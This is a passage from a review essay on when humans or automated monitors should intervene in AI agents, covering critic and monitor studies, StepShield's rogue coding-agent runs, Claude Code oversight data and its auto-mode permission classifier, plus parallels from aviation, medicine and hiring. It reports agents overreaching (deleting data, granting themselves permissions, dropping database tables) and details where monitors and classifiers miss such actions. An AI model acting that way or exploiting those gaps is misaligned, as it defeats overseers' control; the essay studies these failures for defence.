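| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

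MiniMax-M2.1 lost 30 points on GAIA even with the least harmful version. The largest gain anywhere was 2.8 points, close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect. The researchers treat it more as a sign of direction than as a measurement. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so the smaller losses there could be chance.

The critic nevertheless predicted failure well by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.94 on HotPotQA and GAIA tasks it had not seen in training. Given a random step from a failing run and a random step from a successful one, it would rate the failing one as riskier 94% of the time. But AUROC measures only ranking, and a critic can rank runs well while rating nearly all of them above the level at which it intervenes. In the pass of 100 questions, it intervened at least three times on 78 of them. The agent would have got only 42 wrong by itself, so those 78 must include at least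 36 of the 58 it would have got right.

Changing the alarm level did not solve this. On the same test, the agent got 54% right at the best level tried, which was 70%, compared with 57% when left alone. When interrupted at random, as often as the critic did at its normal level, the agent got 49% right, barely below the 51% it got with the critic. A critic with 23 times as many parameters predicted failure no better, perhaps because the researchers had too little varied training data.

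Vasudev and colleagues traced every spoiled run to an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. For example, when asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic objected, so the agent began searching. The critic then objected to the searches, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

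They recommend that a critic never intervene in the first two steps. On HotPotQA, a version that waited until after step five did about as well as the best alarm level. But on ALFWorld, waiting that long removed the benefit. Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late appends, compared with 5.8% without a critic. A waiting period that works for one kind of task therefore may not suit another.

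Even if the critic had known exactly which runs would fail and intervened only in those, the three models would have gained only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Letting the agent finish twice and having a perfect judge pick the better answer would have gained about 7 to 11 points. To do this for the database migration, the company would have to rehearse the job on copies and inspect the results, because it couldn't recover its only customer list once the agent had deleted it.

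One table in the paper conflicts with its main results. It pools the counts for HotPotQA and GAIA and lists 58 rescued and 13 spoiled runs for GLM-4.7, and 66 and 31 for Qwen. If the critic rescued more runs than it spoiled, the success rate must have risen, but neither model's average improved with any version. The two sets of figures therefore cannot describe the same runs. The losses are better supported, because the paper gives the success rates for each repetition, but the pooled values of r and d are not safe to reuse.

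The value of a correction depends on what the agent does afterward. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, a study of chess in which the agent is a person and the overseer is an AI system that can override the person's moves. They point out that the best move in theory may lead to a position that an ordinary player can't handle. Their system learned from human games how players at different levels tend to continue. It then estimated how much each possible override would improve the expected result if the player made all the later moves.

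In chess simulations with few overrides allowed, substituting moves that the player could build on worked better than substituting the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. An experiment with 20 people and 600 games found significant improvements for weaker and middling players, while strong players did about as well as with Stockfish's moves. By the same reasoning, an overseer of a coding agent should prefer a correction the agent can build on, even if an expert would have chosen a different one.

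### When the stakes change the answer

In the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, every failed task counts equally, even a wrong answer about *Roseanne*. In the migration, a rescued failure saves 200 hours of work and a spoiled run wastes one. With the rates from ALFWorld, the critic would rescue 6 of 1,000 runs by an agent that fails 5% of the time, saving 1,200 hours, and spoil 532, wasting 532 hours. The intervention that more than halved the success rate would therefore be worthwhile here, as it would be whenever a rescue saves more than about 89 times as much work as a spoiled run wastes.

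The interventions in the experiment were also mild, since the agent kept working after each one. A shutdown completes no task and ruins any run that would have succeeded, but it may prevent far more harm than a warning the agent can ignore. The rates measured for warnings and rollbacks therefore can't show whether shutting an agent down would be worthwhile.

Vasudev and colleagues advise a company to run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without its critic before deploying the critic. This is sensible for an agent that often fails. But if an agent fails 1% of the time, there is a 60% chance that 50 tasks will contain no failures, in which case the company learns nothing about r. The company could still learn how many good runs the critic spoils, which may be reason enough to reject the critic.

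### Mistakes that agents correct themselves

An overseer can detect a real mistake and still have no reason to step in, because the agent may correct it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725, or 52%, without help. In one run, the agent meant to fill in the departure airport for a flight but clicked on the browser's address bar and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

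Three of the agents worked on largely the same desktop tasks. The one that made the most errors, nearly two per run, recovered from 46% of them. The other two made about one error per run or fewer and recovered from 61% and 66%. With those two, an overseer that responded to every error would step in less often, but a larger share of its interventions would interrupt an agent that would have corrected itself.

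Waiting is still risky. People in the *Overcooked* trials expected their agent to correct itself, but on these figures it would have done so only about half the time. Recovery here also means that the agent removed the obstacle to its task, which is impossible if the obstacle is a table it has permanently deleted. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It beat the best existing method by about 9% on a standard accuracy score, but such a prediction is useful only if the damage can be left until the agent recovers.

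Two language models marked the errors in these recordings, and three researchers then checked every mark. The researchers could see what the models had written, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. An error still uncorrected when the recording ended also counted as unrecovered, though the agent might have fixed it in a longer run.

### Catching a violation in time

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor raises the alarm at the right point, which is a separate question from whether it predicts failure accurately. The test uses runs in which a coding agent goes "rogue", meaning it departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by destroying data or giving itself extra permissions. Each of these runs has a label marking the step where the violation begins.

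The researchers measure timeliness in three ways. The *early intervention rate* is the share of detected rogue runs in which the first alarm comes at the violation or up to three steps later. The *intervention gap* is the average number of steps from the violation to the alarm, with alarms before the violation counted as negative. *Tokens saved* measures how much of the agent's text after the violation, including its commands, would not be carried out if the agent were stopped at the alarm.

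If an agent goes wrong at step 9, three monitors might compare as follows:

| First alarm | Counts as early intervention? | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | No, because nothing has gone wrong yet | −5 |
| Step 10 | Yes | +1 |
| Step 20 | No, because it is too late | +11 |

All three alarms would count as successes under ordinary measures of detection. An average gap can also mislead, since an alarm five steps early and another five steps late average to a gap of zero, the same as perfect timing.

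Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones. Each monitor received one step at a time, before the agent carried it out.

| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Average gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text-matching rules | 86% | 78% | 23% | −5.0 |
| 23 kinds of behavioural constraint | 24% | 25% | 8% | −5.3 |
| Language model | 95% | 6% | 89% | −0.4 |
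| Rules first, language model if unsure | 76% | 44% | 40% | −2.7 |

The rule-based monitor detected 86% of the rogue runs (its recall). But its early intervention rate was 23%, no better than the 24% that raising an alarm at a random step would have given. It matched commands that appear in all sorts of work, so more than three-quarters of its alarms in rogue runs came before any violation. An engineer who stopped the agent at every alarm would prevent most of the violations, but only by stopping most runs, including most of the clean ones.

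Applying the rules first cost about three-quarters less than using a language model at every step. However, the combined monitor repeated many of the rules' false alarms, because steps that the rules classified with high confidence were never passed to the language model.

The language model's 89% did not hold on a larger set of 1,278 runs, where the same monitor had an early intervention rate of 59%, detected 62% of rogue runs and flagged 36% of clean ones. Felicia and colleagues say that the larger set reused the incident templates from the development of the detection rules, which made its clean runs artificially hard for the language model. An alarm was about 17 times as likely in a rogue run as in a clean one on the small set, but only 1.7 times as likely on the large one. An engineer deciding whether to act on an alarm would need to know which figure applied to their own agent.

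Three steps may also be too long to wait, because when one command does all the damage, the monitor has to flag it before it runs. On the larger set, the language model raised the alarm within one step of the violation in only 34% of the rogue runs it detected. The rate of timely alarms fell from 71% in runs of three to eight steps to 47% in runs of 15 to 20. None of the runs was as long as the 40-step migration.

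Language models wrote all the runs. The researchers collected 127 violation patterns from security databases, published AI failures and incidents they had seen themselves, then told the models to produce runs that went wrong at a chosen step. The step where each violation begins is therefore known, which is often not the case in real logs. But the runs are also tidier than real work, where an agent may drift from its task gradually or misunderstand it from the start. The test is better for comparing monitors than for predicting how often one would succeed in a company.

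### Disagreement about when an agent needs help

If developers want a monitor to step in when a sensible person would, people need to agree on when that is. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three trained annotators the same instructions and the same record of a coding agent taking 56 actions to fix a bug in astronomy software. The annotators could mark any action at which they thought the agent should pause, reflect or clarify what it was unsure about.

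The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. They had no flagged action in common, and only six actions had flags from two of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.047. One pair of annotators agreed moderately, while another agreed less often than chance would predict. One annotator had first flagged 53 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

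The study has so few marks that chance alone would usually leave no action flagged by all three, so the lack of a unanimous flag means little. It also covers only one run, so it can't show how much people would disagree about other agents or more obvious problems. But it does show that a monitor's score can depend heavily on whose marks it is compared with.

The annotators of *StepShield* agreed much better, with a score of 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale. They had a more definite task, which was to identify the step where the agent first did something it was not authorised to do. The researchers had already set the answer by telling a language model where to put the violation. The annotators were also four of the paper's authors, who already shared an understanding of what counted as a violation.

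Modgil's annotators had to decide where a struggling agent needed help, how often, and what kind. The agent eventually fixed the bug, so the annotators had no disaster to locate, and stopping the agent altogether would have been needless. One engineer might interrupt a third failed attempt to save time, while another might let the agent learn from it. Engineers at a company can probably agree that an agent must not delete backups. They will probably disagree more about when an agent has been stuck for too long, so the company might do better to test whether help at that point improves the outcome.

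Language models did not settle when an overseer should intervene. A small model asked to judge each action never intervened. Larger ones flagged up to about a third of the actions when they could see the whole run so far, but their choices rarely matched the main annotator's. When asked where the agent should reflect, the same setup flagged six actions on one occasion and 13 on another.

Modgil also tested a monitor that tracked how frustrated a human developer would be in the agent's place. It raised alarms on 39% to 83% of the actions in five runs. Modgil at first attributed this to agents that never recovered from difficulty. A later erratum corrects that explanation. The monitor could not register recovery, and its frustration score did not fade as intended, so it stayed high once it had risen. CUSUM's running sum, by contrast, falls again during ordinary steps. The error does not affect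 the annotators' results, because they worked without the monitor.

### What a learner takes from interventions

Developers can learn from what overseers do while an agent is running, instead of asking people to mark old recordings. In an early example, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person spent four hours watching an AI agent learn to play Atari games and blocking actions that would lead to a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

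When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, this method prevented all of them without affecting what the agent learned. But Saunders and colleagues calculated that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour. Like the models trained to predict when web users would intervene, the second program would also miss whatever its teacher tends to miss.

Later methods use interventions to improve the agent. Much of this work involves robots, with a person who can take the controls at any moment and hand them back. Suppose a robot arm fitting a block into a hole tilts the block at step 30 and jams it at step 40. What the robot learns from a takeover depends on when the person steps in and how the training method uses that moment.

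*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a penalty. The robot learns to avoid situations in which people take over, so the person's corrections do not need to be expert. This is nearly the opposite of safe interruptibility, under which interruptions should not change what the agent learns to do. If a nervous person takes over at step 20, before anything is wrong, the robot is penalised for a sound approach. If the person waits until step 38, the penalty comes eight steps after the tilt, and the robot may need many attempts to connect the two.

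*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method that makes more use of what the person does after taking over. It stores the corrective actions both with the demonstrations the robot learns from and with the robot's ordinary experience. A takeover at step 33 would therefore give the robot an example of straightening a tilted block, while one at step 20 would only show another good approach. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* explains that a robot trained only on good examples can be helpless after a small error, because none of them shows what to do from there. The robot can thus learn the most from a slightly late override, provided it has not yet broken anything.

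Most of the time, the person does nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, use this as evidence too, since someone who could have taken over and didn't was presumably satisfied. Their model assumes that a person compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do. They are likely to intervene if their own action seems better by more than the effort of taking over:

probability of intervening = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − effort),

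where Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. If the robot is heading for a glass jar, the person's action might be worth 3 points more than the robot's. With an effort of 2 points, the probability of intervening is Φ(1), or about 84%. If the jar is plastic and the advantage only 1 point, the probability falls to Φ(−1), about 16%.

The robot learns from both kinds of moment. In a test with a real arm and a block that barely fitted its hole, it reached 80% success after four rounds of training, each with three attempts during which a person could intervene. Other methods trained on the same kind of data improved little. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than a neural network without the formula. However, those people intervened 30% to 40% of the time, so the result may not extend to a competent robot with which they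 would rarely intervene.

The robot can also learn the wrong lesson when a person doesn't step in, because the formula depends on what the person expects the robot to do. Someone who trusts the robot too much won't intervene, and the robot may learn that its mistake was acceptable. A driver on Volvo's test track who watched the car approach an obstacle without intervening would have taught the car that its approach was acceptable. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people predict the robot accurately, and name this as a limitation. Their model also covers only the present moment, so it doesn't account for someone who sees the block tilt at step 30 and waits to find out whether the robot will straighten it.

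*UniIntervene++* goes further and trains a second AI agent alongside the robot to decide when to take over, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still step in as a backup, but now has even less to do while watching two competent agents.

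## Records of overrides in everyday use

Override logs cover months of ordinary work, far longer than a laboratory session. The logs rarely show whether an override was needed, but in some workplaces researchers have found ways to estimate what would have happened without it.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Some of the most detailed records are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. They could also interrupt it during a turn, which lasts from a user's message until the agent stops.

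People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that as people get to know the agent, they stop approving each step but still monitor it and intervene when needed. Users who check every command before it runs have little reason to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to interrupt it if something goes wrong.

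The agent also pauses on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of when it is unsure, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The most common reason it stopped, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

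### Whether more interruptions mean better oversight

Interruptions could become more frequent even if users stepped in less often. Suppose a new user sees five approval requests in each turn and refuses 3% of them, the refusal rate Anthropic published later in 2026. That user refuses something in about 14% of turns and also interrupts 5%. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns steps in about half as often. The figure of five requests is invented, but the example shows why the interruption rate alone is not enough to judge a change in vigilance.

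The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures by experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who were unhappy with the agent may have given up long before that. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

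Many interruptions were not responses to a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about the task. Stopping an agent to run the tests yourself is sensible, but it is weak evidence of whether you could catch a disaster.

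The data also do not show whether an interruption came in time. An engineer who stops the migration at step 22, just before the agent deletes the customer list, counts the same as one who stops it at step 24, after the deletion. To test Anthropic's reading, someone would have to find the turns in which the agent was about to do harm and check how often users stopped it first.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop seems encouraging because a better agent needs fewer interventions, though an overseer who has stopped paying attention also intervenes less.

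*SWE-chat*, an independent study by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The agent asked for clarification less often, in about 3% of turns, which is far below the rate Anthropic had reported. The developers in this sample were early adopters who knew that others could read their sessions, so both sets of figures could be correct.

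These developers mostly waited for the agent to finish before objecting. They corrected the work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. Waiting is reasonable for code, which the agent can rewrite, but an objection comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database table.

Baumann and colleagues also found a possible gap in users' vigilance. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, the changes introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and the agent wrote it together, yet users interrupted at similar rates in both cases. Part of the difference in weaknesses may come from the kinds of project people hand over entirely.

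Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, suggests that knowing the subject helps. Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice. Sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15% of the time for experts and 4% for novices. But Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent, so the measure of expertise already includes some of the skill it is used to explain.

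### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests when asked for approval at every step. It describes a system that makes these decisions for them. Reading files and editing code inside the project folder need no approval, because a user can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one before it runs.

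The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons more carefully and makes the final decision. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a dangerous action, or the output of the agent's tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

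| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach allowed | Artificial leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A false positive here is a needless but mild override. The agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and usually finds another way, so the user loses a little time. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands control to the user. If the agent is running unattended, the system stops the process instead, so a few false alarms can end a run that was going well.

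If every step of a healthy 40-step migration went through the classifier, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one needless block would be about 15%. With the first stage alone, the chance would be 97%, and few people would keep using a system that interrupted almost every job.

A false negative does far more harm, because the dangerous action goes ahead and the user may not be watching. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

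Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless block. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The second stage then prevents about 810 needless blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action, so it is worth having if a miss does less harm than about 780 needless blocks, or 13 hours of lost time at a minute per block. On these assumptions, the engineer who could lose 200 hours of work should use the first stage alone, which blocks more actions, while someone tidying up a test project should use both.

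The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

### Comparing the classifier with people

A careful engineer might do better than the classifier, but many users don't review carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. The high approval rate could be correct, since most individual commands are harmless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

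The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding a human check after the classifier would have helped little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

These testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so an engineer moving a real customer database might check commands more carefully. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so it cannot show how many harmless commands each would have refused. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

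Records from real use support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. At Gusto, a payroll company, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the number of blocks doesn't show whether they were justified.

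The classifier performs much worse when the user's instructions are ambiguous. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The system let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to files within the project, which the classifier did not check.

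Even among the 160 actions it did see, it blocked about 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the harmless ones, so on that test users could not tell from a block whether an action was dangerous. Ji and colleagues say that their results do not contradict Anthropic's because they deliberately tested hard cases, but a request such as "move the database and tidy up" is ambiguous in the same way as those cases.

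A classifier that sees only a command may also be unable to tell what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which auto mode allowed a migration command that the user had requested, but the command also dropped three database tables. The paper's alternative first runs each command in an isolated copy and reports the effects to the model that decides whether to allow it. In the copy, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the model to block the command without reading the program's code. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, so testing commands this way need not delay the work much.

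### People who overrule algorithms

Economists can study a longer record of overrides because companies and courts have used algorithms to recommend decisions for years. The person in charge can usually ignore the recommendation, and researchers can sometimes work out whether ignoring it was wise.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The companies introduced a job test at different times in different places, which let the researchers compare hires made with and without it. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still choose whom to hire. People hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

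The researchers then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was available. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires. An increase of one standard deviation in the exception rate went with about 5% shorter employment. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better hires.

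Some places may have had jobs that good applicants didn't want, which could explain both the exceptions and the early departures. But when managers passed over a green applicant and hired that person later, he or she still tended to stay longer than the yellow applicant hired first. The researchers also found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

A judge's overrides are harder to evaluate. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge orders detention, nobody can see whether the defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) addressed this problem by studying a court that assigned cases to judges nearly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants on average. They used the outcomes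 of people released by lenient judges to help estimate what would have happened to similar people whom stricter judges detained.

In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. A court that abolished overrides would improve most judges' decisions but lose the gains from the few who override well.

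In a field experiment at a car parts seller, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) studied merchants who could override a data-driven tool for deciding what to stock. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* reports that these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They added value on products whose sales were still growing, for which past sales are a poor guide, but lost money on established products, where the tool had plenty of history to learn from.

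Overrides can improve average accuracy. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of them, people's adjustments made the computer's forecasts more accurate. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. This may be because people needed a good reason, such as a coming promotion, to make a large change, but made small ones just because the forecast looked slightly off.

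All these people overruled a recommendation before anything happened and with no accident imminent, so the studies are evidence about needless overrides but not late ones. An engineer who followed the successful minority would intervene when they had a specific fact the agent lacked, such as a legal duty to keep old records, and would be wary of stopping a step just because it looks odd.

### Auto GCAS: an override at the last moment

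Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a machine that oversees a competent human pilot and takes control when a crash is imminent. Lockheed Martin developed it with an Air Force laboratory and NASA, and it entered service in late 2014.

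Earlier systems only warned the pilot, so they could not help one who was unconscious. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the technology at the time, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them.

The designers therefore gave more weight to leaving the pilot alone than to preventing crashes. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces open-source versions for other aircraft, lists the requirements in order:

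1. *Do no harm.* If the system cannot verify what its sensors report, it switches itself off, since a mistaken recovery could fly the aircraft into the ground.
2. *Do not interfere.* It acts only if a collision is imminent.
3. *Avoid ground collisions.*

Preventing crashes is the safety system's last priority because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it then prevents no crashes. An unexpected pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot who was flying safely.

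The system decides when to take over by predicting the aircraft's path from its position, speed and performance, and comparing that path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It starts the manoeuvre at the last moment that still prevents the crash.

In a simplified example, a jet flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive loses 125 metres of height every second. When it pulls up at that speed, it follows an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres and loses roughly another 210 metres before levelling out. If rolling level and building up the pull takes one second, the system can wait until the jet is about 340 metres above the ground before starting the recovery. Starting three seconds earlier would be safer, but the system would then take over at about 710 metres, where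 a pilot attacking a target might be flying intentionally.

The designers also had to find out what pilots would consider a nuisance. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes developing the criteria with a version of the recovery that pilots start by hand. Pilots want some margin, so they pull up before the last possible moment. If the automatic recovery starts after a conscious pilot would have pulled up, but while the aircraft can still clear the ground, it can save the pilot without interfering.

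The pilot can override the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) at any time. Host explains in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system on the F-35A first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes temporary control, steers the aircraft out of danger and then gives control back.

The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) shows the system's fourth confirmed save. A student training with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the aircraft dived. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover but could do nothing else. The system rolled the F-16 upright and began a climb. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder on the controls.

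Lockheed Martin credits the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped build the system, but their claims are easier to believe than most claims about successful overrides because the laws of physics leave little doubt that a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would have crashed.

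The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. According to FAA VAIL Project, no F-16 with the system had crashed this way in more than eight years. The system could still miss some cases, because it is designed to do nothing when it detects that its sensor data may be unreliable.

Lockheed Martin counts the F-16 system's saves but gives no rate for needless activations, and the system's reputation for having few of them rests mainly on its designers' accounts. A version for small civil aircraft has worked less well. In tests, more than 30% of flights had a needless activation, especially around airports, where aircraft fly close to the ground on purpose.

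Small aircraft are also harder to protect because they cannot climb as steeply as a fighter. But they can turn more sharply, so the civil designs select a climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

### When the overseer gets out of practice

Auto GCAS intervenes so rarely that pilots still do all the ordinary flying. Other automatic systems help throughout a task, and the people who use them may lose the ability to do it without them. Bainbridge predicted this for industrial plants, and a colonoscopy study offers some evidence of it among doctors who use AI.

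During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors in the study were experienced and continued to do some examinations without it.

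The researchers compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after:

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. They suggest that doctors who get used to the marks on the screen may search less attentively without them.

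But this was an observational study that didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so something else that changed at the same time could have lowered detection. For instance, the total number of colonoscopies in the comparison rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Different patients also came in the two periods, and the adjustments can only account for differences the centres recorded.

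Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They knew when the system was off, and might have looked harder if they had been told that all future examinations would be unaided. Three months is also too short to show whether detection would keep falling, level off or recover with practice.

The study measured how well the doctors found adenomas with the AI switched off. This did not test them as overseers either, because supervising the AI means noticing the adenomas it misses while it is running.

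## What supervisors report and how they are blamed

Records of overrides rarely include the overseer's reasons. Researchers have asked senior doctors why they step in, because a doctor supervising a trainee faces much the same choice as the engineer watching the migration. The trainee handles most cases well and needs freedom to learn the rest, but a patient may suffer if the supervisor waits too long.

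### Letting a trainee make a mistake

Senior doctors sometimes see a mistake coming and let it happen. Jennifer Klasen, a surgeon in Basel, calls this "allowing failure" when the supervisor could intervene but thinks the trainee is likely to gain more from the mistake than the patient stands to lose.

In one set of interviews, 19 supervisors described 48 times they had let a trainee make a mistake. The mistakes involved operations, drug doses, diagnosis and communication. Most of the supervisors thought the patient had suffered little, and many explained how they had been ready to step in. They expected every trainee to fail eventually and wanted the first failure to happen with an expert present. A supervisor who allows a mistake relies on knowing the last moment when stepping in would still help, since a surgeon can let a trainee start a poor cut only if there is still time to stop it or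 repair it.

The supervisors found it harder to say how they decided. In interviews, 19 supervisors described their decisions as intuitive and made on the spot. Looking back, they could name four influences: the patient, the trainee, the surroundings and themselves. But people can give sensible reasons afterwards that played little part in the decision. A separate study of supervisors paired with trainees found no consistent link between what prompted the supervision, how competent the supervisor thought the trainee was, and what the supervisor did.

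In a telephone survey of senior trainees in paediatrics, 96% said they always or often learned from their own medical errors, while half said they rarely or never learned from a fellow trainee's. Making an error can also be painful. When 114 junior doctors thought back to a significant mistake, 81% reported remorse and 72% guilt. Klasen, Teunissen and colleagues interviewed 15 trainees for *Trainees' perceptions of being allowed to fail in clinical training* and describe failure as both valuable for learning and emotionally draining.

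This reason for holding back doesn't apply to a coding agent that starts each job unchanged by the last.

### When checking turns into taking over

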